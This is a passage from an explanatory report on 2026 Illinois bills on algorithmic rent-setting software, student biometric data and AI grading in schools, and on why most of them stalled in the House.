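| Software trained on rivals' latest leases recommends rents using only the landlord's own data | Probably allowed |

The last two rows show the bill's main weaknesses. Rents agreed four months ago are still a useful guide to what a competitor charges, particularly when most leases last a year.

The training exemption could matter more. SB 343 allows companies to use private information for "research, testing, and training for software development". A model trained on last week's leases from every large building in Chicago could learn how the landlords respond to empty apartments and use that in its recommendations. A court might decide that such recommendations are still "based on" private data, but the exemption gives the software company a good defense. The federal settlement avoids this gap by making RealPage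 wait at least 12 months before training on private data.

### Who could be sued, and by whom

Subsection (6) covers anyone who engages in price coordination, which would include the software company. It also covers anyone who uses, subscribes to or contracts with a service that involves price coordination, which would include the landlord. The bill adds two paragraphs to subsection (1) of the Antitrust Act that would cover landlords who agree with competitors to fix rents or coordinate prices.

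The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or impose a penalty of up to $1 million on a corporation and $100,000 on anyone else. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 10/7* already provides these remedies. A renter who paid too much could also sue.

The drafters seem not to have updated the rest of the Antitrust Act to match the new subsection (6). The Act triples damages for violations of subsection (1) and sets out what a plaintiff can recover under (2), (3) and (4), but SB 343 doesn't add (6) to either rule. Renters could sue under (6), but a court would have to decide how much they could recover. They would probably get their actual losses, but it is less clear who would pay their lawyers.

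A similar difference applies to criminal cases. A knowing violation of subsection (1) is a felony (FindLaw, *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 10/6*, 2025), but a violation of subsection (6) would not be, so a landlord would not face prosecution merely for subscribing to software covered by subsection (6).

### The Realtors' objection

Illinois REALTORS, the state's association of real estate agents, opposed the bill because, according to its *May 15, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026), the amendment "shifts liability for antitrust violations onto end users", including landlords. The group argued that many rental platforms now include AI and that most landlords would have no idea whether it was fixing prices. Its *May 22, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026) said that the software provider should be liable instead of the user, particularly when the user is a "mom and pop" landlord.

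The bill's text only partly supports this. It defines price coordination as collecting the data and recommending rents, so it does not shift liability away from software companies. RealPage would be liable along with its customers.

The Realtors are right, however, that a landlord could break the law without knowing it. Suppose a woman who owns 12 apartments collects rent through an app that also suggests what to charge. She cannot tell whether the suggestion comes from public listings or from other customers' leases. If it comes from the leases, she violates subsection (6) by subscribing, even if she ignores every suggestion. The attorney general would be unlikely to pursue her, but the bill does not protect her.

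The objection is much weaker for large landlords, which have lawyers who can read the contract. The Justice Department alleges that Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed to give RealPage its private data and understood that using the software was likely to align its pricing with competitors'.

Guzmán does not seem to have answered the objection directly in public. Her general position was that landlords are participants in the scheme, not its victims. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats after the committee vote, she called the practice "digital price fixing" and said, "We cannot allow landlords to collude through software designed to maximize profits."

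The Realtors also said that RealPage had supplied the amendment's language. If so, the company may have hoped to shape a law it could accept, since it had already agreed to stricter limits in the federal case. But the idea of making landlords liable predates the amendment. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1996* (2025), Guzmán's original bill, would have barred landlords from subscribing to such services at all.

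#### How other places treat landlords

SB 343 resembles the End Rent Fixing Act, a bill in Congress that would also ban landlords from contracting with companies that coordinate rents. New York State and several cities have adapted that bill for their own use, according to *The End Rent Fixing Act of 2025*, a summary from Senator Wyden's office.

Proposals in California gave more protection to landlords who don't know how their software works. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Housing rental rates and occupancy levels* (2025) describes a bill that would prohibit "knowingly" using a shared rental algorithm. Another bill, SB 295, would have made landlords liable if they knew or should have known that the algorithm used competitors' data and that a competitor was also using it. The California Apartment Association reported that the bill's sponsor decided not to move it forward.

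A "knows or should know" test would address most of the Realtors' objection without giving landlords the complete exemption the group wanted. If only software companies were liable, landlords would have little reason to ask where a recommendation came from, even though they supply the data and collect the higher rent. Illinois could also protect landlords who get a written statement from the software company that its product follows the law. The proposed federal settlement with Willow Bridge has a similar provision. If Willow Bridge switches to another firm's pricing software, it must obtain a certification that the product meets the settlement's terms or accept a monitor.

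### The Senate votes

Guzmán filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 343* (2026) on 11 May. The Executive Committee backed it 9–4 on party lines two days later, after a Realtors' representative testified against it. The Realtors then asked Guzmán to remove the words that made users liable. On 21 May the Senate adopted her amendment unchanged and passed the bill 34–21.

The Realtors called the Senate vote a "partisan roll call", which was nearly right. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 343 Third Reading* (2026) shows that all 19 Republicans and two Democrats, Michael Hastings and Patrick Joyce, voted no. Four other Democrats did not vote.

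SB 340 won broad Republican support after Senator Laura Murphy dropped private lawsuits from the bill. Guzmán made no concessions on SB 343, which may partly explain why it won less Republican support, though Republicans may also have been less willing to regulate landlords than technology companies. The Realtors took their request to Representative Maurice West of Rockford, SB 343's House sponsor.

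## SB 415 and SB 416: facial recognition and AI grading in schools

SB 415, from Senator Karina Villa of West Chicago, would bar school districts from using facial recognition and other biometric systems on students except for teaching. SB 416, from Senator Robert Martwick of Chicago, would require districts to prohibit teachers from letting AI decide grades. Both bills later stalled in the House.

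Both bills grew out of Martwick's more ambitious SB 3735. According to the *End of Session Report* (2026) from the Illinois Association of School Boards (IASB), that bill would have let families opt out of school-issued devices, receive comparable paper assignments, and ask a teacher to review any AI-generated grade. It would also have banned the use of biometric systems on students and stopped companies from selling information they collect for schools. IASB testified at the April hearing that letting students opt out of technology completely would cause serious problems for districts. The May bills left out the device opt-out, the right to a human review, and the limits on companies.

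Students had a part in both bills. Villa told Schweikert that students in her district were worried about what happened to their biometric data. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Sen. Martwick testifies in the Senate Executive Committee*, Martwick called SB 416 "an initiative of students" who had organized its supporters.

### How a school camera recognizes a face

An ordinary security camera only records video. Facial recognition software finds each face in the picture and turns it into a list of numbers, called a template. It compares that template with others in a database and scores how similar they are. If a score passes a set threshold, the software reports a match. The ACLU of Illinois' *HB 5521* (2026), which supports a separate bill to restrict police use of the technology, also describes searching a database for a match.

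A school might add people it wants to keep out to the database, such as an expelled student or a parent under a court order. It could also add its own students, to take attendance or find a missing child. The system stores these people's face templates and usually keeps a log of matches, with the time, camera and a picture. It has to scan everyone who walks past, including children, to find one banned adult.

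Lowering the match threshold helps the system find more of the people the school is looking for, but it also produces more false matches.

### What SB 415 would bar

Illinois already limits what schools can do with students' biometric data. Since 2007, the School Code has required districts to get written permission to collect it, from a parent or from a student who is 18 or older. Districts may use the data only for identification or fraud prevention. They must destroy it within 30 days after the student leaves or the family asks them to stop using it, and they cannot deny services to a student whose family refuses permission. The state's better-known biometric law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), does not cover public school districts.

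Senator Karina Villa's *Villa measure to protect students' biometric data passes Senate* presents the right to opt out as something SB 415 would guarantee. Families already have that right, which the bill calls an "existing option".

The engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning education*, would bar school districts from acquiring biometric systems to use on students except for "legitimate instructional purposes, as determined by a school district". By the 2027–28 school year, districts would also have to limit their existing systems to those purposes. The rules cover fingerprints, voices, hands and eyes as well as faces. A district could still buy cameras that come with facial recognition if it disabled the feature so that nobody could use it on students. It would not violate the purchase ban if it had no reasonable knowledge that the software had such a feature.

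Logging in to a school laptop with a fingerprint would count as instructional, because the bill expressly allows identification systems built into school-issued devices. A fingerprint scanner in the lunch line is harder to justify because buying lunch is not instruction, and a hallway camera used to identify banned visitors is even harder to justify.

SB 415's main weakness is that each district would decide what "instructional" means, without having to publish its reasons or get the state's approval. A school board could declare that safe hallways are necessary for learning and keep its cameras running. A court might reject that argument, but the bill sets no penalty and gives families no new right to sue.

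The school boards raised a different concern, telling senators that districts have good educational reasons to use technology that accesses biometric information, particularly for students with special needs (IASB, 2026). The bill expressly does not override federal disability law, which should protect tools that a student's education plan requires.

### What Villa changed after the hearing

At the committee hearing on 13 May, Villa promised an amendment on existing contracts, existing data, and whether the bill applied to students, teachers or visitors. The amendment she filed on 19 May fully covered only existing contracts.

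| | Text of 11 May | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed before 2027 | No exception | May run to their end, but not be extended or renewed |
| Contracts signed from 1 January 2027 | No rule | Terms that conflict with the law are void |
| Notice to families | None | Districts with earlier contracts must tell families by 2027–28 that they can stop the use of a student's data |
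| School-issued devices | Not mentioned | Identification and fraud prevention count as instructional |
| Deleting stored data | 30 days after a student leaves or a family asks | Same |
| Teachers and visitors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

IASB had asked for existing contracts to be protected. The exception has no time limit, so a district could sign a ten-year contract in December 2026 and use facial recognition until 2036, if parents gave the permission the School Code already requires.

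The amendment did little about data that schools already held. A district that switched off its system in 2027 could keep a ninth grader's face template until the student graduated, unless the family asked for its removal. Villa's 2025 bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, was much stricter and gave districts 30 days after the law took effect to destroy the student biometric data they held.

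The bill is also unclear about whom it covers. The ban on new purchases applies to systems for use "on students", but the rule on existing systems does not mention students. Read literally, that rule could force a district to remove a fingerprint clock that only teachers use. The section's heading, "Student biometric information", suggests that Villa did not intend this. A camera meant for visitors would probably be banned if students also walked past it, because the software would have to scan them too.

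### Student privacy against school security

John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said at the hearing that he put "a greater priority on the safety of the students in school". He accepted that the technology might not yet be precise but expected it to keep improving.

The first of Villa's two arguments for the bill was that schools could misuse biometric data or lose it in a breach. That risk is real. In December 2024, a hacker broke into PowerSchool, a company that keeps records for schools across North America, and stole the data of tens of millions of students. If facial data were stolen, students couldn't replace it the way they can a password.

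In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Villa advances measure to secure students biometric information*, Villa also argued that systems such as facial recognition had already led to discrimination that fell most heavily on Black and Brown students. The statement gives no figures or examples.

The best-known measurements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software. In 2019 it published results for 189 programs, using about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. False matches were also more common for women than for men, and for children than for middle-aged adults. The most accurate programs had much smaller gaps, and software has improved since 2019, so the gaps may be smaller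 in a system that a school would buy today. Still, error rates can differ greatly between groups of students, and a program's average error rate doesn't show those differences.

Small error rates also add up. In a hypothetical school, 1,500 students each pass a camera four times a day, for a total of 6,000 scans. The software wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 scans for 1,200 of the students and once in 1,000 scans for the other 300.

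| | Scans a day | False match rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 students | 4,800 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.48 |
| 300 students | 1,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.20 |

The school would get eight or nine false alarms in a five-day week, and about 70% of them would involve a fifth of the students. Staff could dismiss most false alarms by comparing the two pictures. If staff called the police first, a false alarm could frighten or endanger the student.

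Better software would reduce this problem, as Curran expects, but facial recognition would still only find people who are already in the database. It might stop an expelled student at the door, but it would not recognize a stranger with no history at the school. In a 2023 study, New York's state technology office cited one research group's finding that 70% of school shooters from 1980 to 2019 were current students. Few of them would have been on a list of people to keep out. After that study, New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in schools but left decisions on other biometric tools to districts.

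The security argument is therefore strongest for a specific, known person, such as a parent who has threatened to abduct a child. SB 415 makes no exception for such a case. A narrow exception, limited to a short list of named adults and requiring quick deletion of every other scan, would have answered Curran better than leaving districts to interpret the word "instructional" broadly.

Republicans on the committee voted for the bill despite their doubts. Curran also voted for Villa's second amendment, which the committee backed 11–0 on 20 May (roll call in Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 415*, 2026). The full Senate passed the bill the next day. Li Arellano, a Republican senator from Dixon, told WAND that biometric information had its uses but that it was important to keep children and their data safe.

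### What SB 416 would require

Martwick's bill is barely a page long. Under the engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*, every school board would have to adopt a policy on AI by the 2027–28 school year. The policy would have to:

- prohibit teachers from using an AI tool to assign a score or grade "for any task that requires professional judgment";
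- require the district to approve any AI model used in relation to students or their work, and to send schools a list of approved models each year and after every change.

The first version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 416* (2026), set a deadline of the 2026–27 school year and required the school board itself to approve models. News reports in May described that version. Martwick's second amendment delayed the deadline by a year and let the district approve models, so the elected board would not have to vote on each one. It also added the list and a clause on federal disability law.

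IASB had called the first version "a reasonable first step" but asked that school boards get more time to review and adopt their policies. It also wanted the state to wait for AI guidance that the Illinois State Board of Education planned to publish in July 2026, only weeks before the original deadline.

The grading ban is narrower than the senators' summaries suggest. It covers only grading that requires professional judgment, a phrase the bill does not define. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Martwicks measure to keep artificial intelligence from grading student work passes* omits this limit and describes a ban on using AI to grade a student's work. Grading an essay requires professional judgment, but grading a multiple-choice quiz with an answer key almost certainly does not. Grading a math problem with partial credit for the working is somewhere in between.

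The approval rule is broader, and it is awkward to apply because it covers AI "models", while schools mostly buy products. The company behind a writing app can change the model inside it without telling anyone, so a district might approve an app in August and have an unapproved model in its classrooms by October. The bill also sets no standard for approval, so a district could approve a model without testing its accuracy or checking how it handles student data.

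### One teacher, three uses of AI

Ms. Rivera, a hypothetical English teacher in Peoria, has 90 essays to grade and an AI model that her district has approved. She could use the model in three ways.

| What the AI does | What Ms. Rivera does | Under a policy that follows SB 416 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes comments on each essay | Reads the essay, edits the comments and chooses the grade | Allowed |
| Suggests 78 out of 100 | Reads the essay and decides between 78 and another grade | Probably allowed |
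| Puts 78 straight into the gradebook | Nothing | Banned |

Suggested grades cause the most trouble. Ms. Rivera assigns the grade herself if she reads an essay and decides on 84, but the AI has in effect done the grading if she is tired and accepts all 90 suggestions after a glance. The gradebook looks the same in both cases. Even a careful teacher may be influenced by a number she has already seen. A district could require teachers to choose a grade before they see the suggestion, or ban suggested grades altogether, since SB 416 sets only minimum requirements.

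Students would not necessarily know which method she had used, because the bill does not require her to tell them. The right to a human review in SB 3735 is also gone. Despite its title, the Student Educational Technology Rights Act gives students no rights they could use themselves.

Legislators went further to protect teachers whose own work is assessed with AI in SB 2909, a teacher evaluation bill that both chambers passed in the same session. According to IASB, it bars evaluators from using AI to score any task that requires professional judgment, a phrase SB 416 also uses. It also requires evaluators and teachers to disclose which AI tools they use and why, and expressly allows AI for administrative tasks. Adding the disclosure requirement and the permission for administrative use to SB 416 would have made Ms. Rivera's position much clearer.

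### Is AI grading biased?

Martwick told the committee that AI grading relied on "implicit biases that are built into the systems". When the bill passed, he added that language models were prone to hallucinating, or making things up. He cited no research for either claim in those statements.

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, which runs the GRE exam, tested AI grading for bias in 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score about 13,000 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, without giving it any scored examples. Trained graders had already scored these essays from 1 to 6. On average, GPT-4o's scores were about 0.9 points lower than the human graders' scores. For Asian American students, the gap was about 1.1 points.

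This partly supports Martwick. The model graded everyone harshly and one group slightly more so, and members of that group would have had no way to notice. But the extra penalty was about 0.2 points on a six-point scale, and the study found no explanation for it. The human scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. AI companies have since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which may have smaller or different biases. The result is a good reason for districts to test a model on their own students' work before approving it, which SB 416 does not require.

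Teachers can be biased too. In an experiment that David Quinn published in 2020, more than 1,500 teachers rated a second grader's piece of writing. The text was the same except for a brother's name, which suggested that the author was either Black or white. Teachers were about 5 percentage points less likely to rate the writing at grade level when the name suggested a Black author. The difference disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria.

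Bias alone is therefore a weak reason to ban AI grading, because human grading has the same fault. Martwick has a better argument in accountability. A student can ask Ms. Rivera why an essay got 78, and she can reconsider. An AI model can also produce an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached the score, and the model is not accountable to the student's parents.

The Executive Committee backed Martwick's second amendment 11–0 on 20 May, and the Senate passed SB 416 by 57–0 the next day. FastDemocracy's *EDUCATION-TECH* lists Curran among the 57 yes votes. Three Republicans, Arellano, Donald DeWitte and Sally Turner, became co-sponsors. DeWitte and Turner joined on 29 May, when the bill was already pending in the House.

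## What the House did with the other six bills

The House passed none of the other six proposals. It sent five of the bills back to its Rules Committee on 31 May, the last scheduled day of the spring session. The sixth, SB 343, became law, but only after the House removed everything about rents and turned it into a bill about acquiring land near Chicago.

| Bill | What the Senate passed | Last recorded action | Date |
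|---|---|---|---|
| SB 316 | Rules for companion chatbots | Returned to House Rules Committee | 31 May 2026 |
| SB 317 | Disclosure by customer service chatbots | Returned to House Rules Committee | 31 May 2026 |
| SB 340 | Consumer data privacy | Returned to House Rules Committee | 31 May 2026 |
| SB 343 | Ban on rent coordination | Became Public Act 104-0805, on a different subject | 7 August 2026 |
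| SB 415 | Limits on student biometric data | Returned to House Rules Committee | 31 May 2026 |
| SB 416 | School policies on AI and grading | Returned to House Rules Committee | 31 May 2026 |

These entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's record as of 31 August, before the autumn veto session. That session ended on 3 December, and nothing reported from it suggests that the House took up any of the five bills in its Rules Committee.

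### How SB 343 became a land bill

The new SB 343 lets Cook County and Calumet City, a suburb south of Chicago, use "quick-take" proceedings to acquire certain property, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Quick-take is a fast form of eminent domain in which the government can take ownership of private land before a court settles the final price. The power lasts for up to two years.

The House amended and passed the bill on 31 May, and the Senate agreed to the change the same day. Senator Napoleon Harris III replaced Graciela Guzmán as chief sponsor. Rachel Ventura had signed on as a co-sponsor on 13 May, when the bill was about rents, and the legislature's website still lists it among her bills.

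SB 343 was useful to the House for the same reason shell bills are useful to the Senate. The Senate had already passed the bill, so once the House replaced the text, it needed only one more Senate vote.

SB 343 is the only one of the six bills known to have received a House vote. LegiScan lists a committee vote and a floor vote, but does not show whether the committee voted on rents or land. The full House never voted on the rent ban.

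Neither Guzmán nor Maurice West, the bill's House sponsor in May, seems to have explained publicly why the rent text was dropped. The Realtors had asked West to remove landlords' liability, and SB 343 was the only bill in the package with no Republican votes in the Senate. Those facts may have made it the easiest bill to give up, but that is a guess.

Landlords in Illinois can still use the software, subject to existing antitrust law and the RealPage settlements, even though tracking sites now list SB 343 as passed.

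### Ten days in the House

The Senate passed SB 317, the customer service chatbot bill, on 21 May. FastDemocracy shows that the bill reached the House that day, had its first reading, and went through the Rules Committee to the Executive Committee. The House extended the bill's deadline to 31 May, which left ten days for a committee hearing and two more readings.

House Rule 21 requires a committee to give public notice of the bills it plans to hear, normally at least six days ahead, so a bill that arrived on 21 May would have had to wait until 27 May for a hearing. On 25 May Representative Elizabeth "Lisa" Hernandez moved to suspend the rule, and the House agreed by 66–29.

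That vote is weak evidence of what members thought of SB 317, because Hernandez's motion evidently covered a list of bills. The same motion and tally appear in the histories of SB 315, SB 318 and SB 343. According to FastDemocracy, they also appear in the history of SB 3384, Laura Ellman's earlier companion chatbot bill, which had never left the Senate.

Suspending Rule 21 is also common late in a session. On 12 May the House assigned another Senate bill to its Labor and Commerce Committee and suspended the rule for it the same day, by a vote of 75–36 with one member voting present, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Passed to Opposite Chamber* (2026).

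The suspension allowed the Executive Committee to hear SB 317 quickly but did not require it to. Lobbyists were preparing for action on the chatbot bills, since NetChoice sent the committee its objections to SB 316 on 27 May. But no committee or floor vote on SB 316, SB 317, SB 340, SB 415 or SB 416 seems to have followed. When the deadline passed on 31 May, all five went back to the Rules Committee under House Rule 19(a).

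The Rules Committee can hold a bill indefinitely, and ordinary members have little chance of forcing it out. In an earlier General Assembly, Tom Demmer, then one of two Republicans on the five-member committee, told Capitol News Illinois that bypassing it required three-fifths of the Democratic caucus and three-fifths of the Republican caucus. He said this was a stricter requirement than the one for amending the state constitution. If that rule still applies, whether a bill gets a floor vote depends largely on the Speaker's allies on the committee, no matter how many members would vote for it.

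Ten days was short, but long enough for the House to pass some bills. SB 315 and SB 318 arrived on the same day as SB 317 and needed the same suspension of Rule 21, and SB 315 passed the House six days later. The timetable may explain why the House did not pass all eight bills, but not why it chose SB 315 and SB 318.

### The House's own AI agenda

The House had been working on AI separately from the Senate. Early in 2026 Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch set up a House Democratic AI Working Group, with Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz of Glenview as its chair. In an end-of-session statement, the Illinois House Democrats (2026) credited her with guiding three measures through the General Assembly:

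- HB 5511, on children's use of social media, which she sponsored;
- SB 318, the ticket bot bill;
- SB 315, the bill on frontier AI developers.

Gong-Gershowitz was also the chief House sponsor of SB 317, which her statement does not mention. The bill did not get a vote in the House, even though its sponsor chaired the working group and only one senator had opposed it.

#### HB 5511 and children's safety

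The Illinois House Democrats call HB 5511 the Child Social Media Safety Act and describe it as a ban on addictive algorithmic feeds. The bill also covers how an app knows that a user is a child. According to the *2026 End-Of-Session Recap* (2026), which the lobbying firm Government Strategies wrote for its clients, makers of devices and operating systems would have to send social media platforms a signal giving the user's age category. The platforms would then have to apply default privacy and safety settings for minors, limit some features, and give parents more control. The state could enforce these rules through the Consumer Fraud Act.

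Governor JB Pritzker supported HB 5511 and had made regulating social media algorithms one of his priorities for the session. Both chambers passed the bill and sent it to him.

HB 5511 overlaps only partly with SB 316. SB 316's limits on sexual material would apply only when a chatbot company knew that a user was a minor. The company could learn this from an age signal from the user's phone, if companion apps count as covered platforms under HB 5511. SB 316's central requirement, a protocol for users who talk about suicide, appears in neither description of HB 5511.

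#### Personal data and prices

HB 4248, a House bill on "surveillance pricing" from Representative Maura Hirschauer of Batavia, came closer to the subject of SB 340. It would have stopped companies from using personal data such as a customer's age, income, zip code or browsing history to set an individual price, with exceptions for loyalty programs and credit checks. SB 340 would have let people opt out of some uses of the same data, but it would not have banned personalized prices.

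HB 4248 got much further than the five Senate bills. The House passed it 78–19 and the Senate passed an amended version 41–16, but the House adjourned without voting on the change (Szalinski, Hytrek and Schweikert, 2026, *Glock Ban, Prescription Drug Board Among Measures That Stall in Final Days*).

Representative Mary Beth Canty was working on a narrower privacy bill, SB 93, on consumers' health data. The legislature's website still labels it as a bill on food additives, so its text seems to have a history similar to SB 343's. The ACLU had led the effort for several years. Government Strategies blames "significant industry opposition" for the bill's failure in the spring. No one has publicly given as specific an explanation for SB 340, which would have banned the sale of health data and other sensitive information.

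Legislators did act on targeted advertising, but through the tax system. SB 3019, the revenue bill they passed with the budget, puts a 10% tax on targeted advertising services in Illinois once gross receipts exceed $1 million in a 12-month period. It also charges large social media platforms a monthly fee based on their number of Illinois users. The budget includes about $200 million from the fee but nothing from the advertising tax in its first year, because legislators expected legal trouble. Neither measure gives consumers the opt-out right that SB 340 would have created.

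### Why the bills stalled

No sponsor or House leader seems to have given a public reason for leaving any of the five bills in committee. Government Strategies reports that the bills were under active consideration until the final days but does not explain what stopped each one.

The firm's general explanation is that the House and Senate calendars overlapped less than usual in the spring, so members, their staff and the governor's office had fewer chances to negotiate. Many disputes were therefore still open in the last hours. Legislators released thousands of pages of budget bills shortly before the final votes and were still amending parts of the package after 2 a.m. on 1 June.

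Relations between the chambers were also poor. On the day the Senate passed the AI package, Nowicki (2026) wrote in *Session cheat sheet* that the House was "the bigger question". He described a broader discord that showed up in several measures, and he thought it notable that the chambers were cooperating on a cannabis bill.

These accounts are plausible, but they apply to every bill pending in late May, and the legislature still sent 395 bills to the governor.

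Lobbying may have mattered for two of the five. Technology trade groups were still fighting SB 316 and SB 340 when those bills reached the House, and a disputed bill takes more time to settle. But lobbying is a weak explanation for SB 317 and SB 416, which passed the Senate 56–1 and 57–0. The school boards' association had called an early version of SB 416 a reasonable first step.

A better guess is that the House gave priority to bills its own members had already worked on. Daniel Didech had been arguing for a House version of the developer-safety bill before SB 315 arrived, and House lawyers had looked into whether companies could find auditors. Nabeela Syed had filed HB 4984, the ban on speculative tickets, in February. The Senate had spent months on the ideas in the other bills, but its hearings did not commit anyone in the House to them, and House members had ten days to consider the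 final texts.

This explanation is incomplete, because House members had also discussed chatbots at hearings in the spring, and Gong-Gershowitz knew the subject well. SB 317 may have seemed less urgent than a law on catastrophic risks or a popular ban on ticket bots.

### The veto session

In June, Szalinski and colleagues reported that negotiations on stalled legislation could continue over the summer, before the veto session in November or a sitting in January. They listed 11 measures that had not passed, including a prescription drug board and an official state sandwich. The list included HB 4248 but none of the five AI bills.

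By autumn, legislators' attention had moved to other subjects. Miller (2026) began his preview of the veto session, *Major issues vie for legislature's attention*, with the Chicago Bears, who were threatening to move to Indiana. Data centers were also on the agenda. On 25 November, Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner (2026) noted in *State Week* that legislators still had several items left and only three working days in the year to handle them. With one day to go, legislators were still adjusting the Bears bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois state lawmakers still fine-tuning Chicago Bears stadium legislation as clock ticks*.

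The AI bills had no comparable deadline. Legislators could file a chatbot bill again in a few months, but they could not easily bring the Bears back if the team left.

### What can still happen before 13 January

The current General Assembly lasts until 13 January 2027, when the members elected in November take their seats. Until then the old members can meet in a "lame-duck" session, so called because some of them are retiring or have lost their elections. In June, Government Strategies thought such a session was highly probable.

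To pass one of the five bills, the House would first have to get it out of the Rules Committee and through the Executive Committee. A bill that has had only its first reading, as SB 317 had when the House suspended Rule 21, also needs two more readings on different days, so the sitting would have to last at least two days.

House leaders have a reason to wait until January, when the three-fifths rule for an early effective date no longer applies.

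The proposals are not equally close to passing:

| Proposal | What it still needs from the legislature |
|---|---|
| HB 4248, surveillance pricing | A House vote on the Senate's amendment |
| SB 316, SB 317, SB 340, SB 415 and SB 416 | House committee approval and passage, then another Senate vote if the House makes changes |
| The rent ban formerly in SB 343 | A new bill or a rewritten one, and votes in both chambers |

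Guzmán's original rent bill, SB 1996, still exists, but the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. She could try to revive it or put the text into another bill, though either would be hard to finish in a few days.

Any bill that has not passed both chambers before the new members take office will lapse. The Senate's votes in May will no longer count, and sponsors will have to file new bills with new numbers to try again. The previous General Assembly's SB 343, which would have amended the state's dyslexia handbook for schools, lapsed this way in January 2025. Seventeen days later, Don Harmon filed the empty shell bill that became the rent bill and then the land bill.
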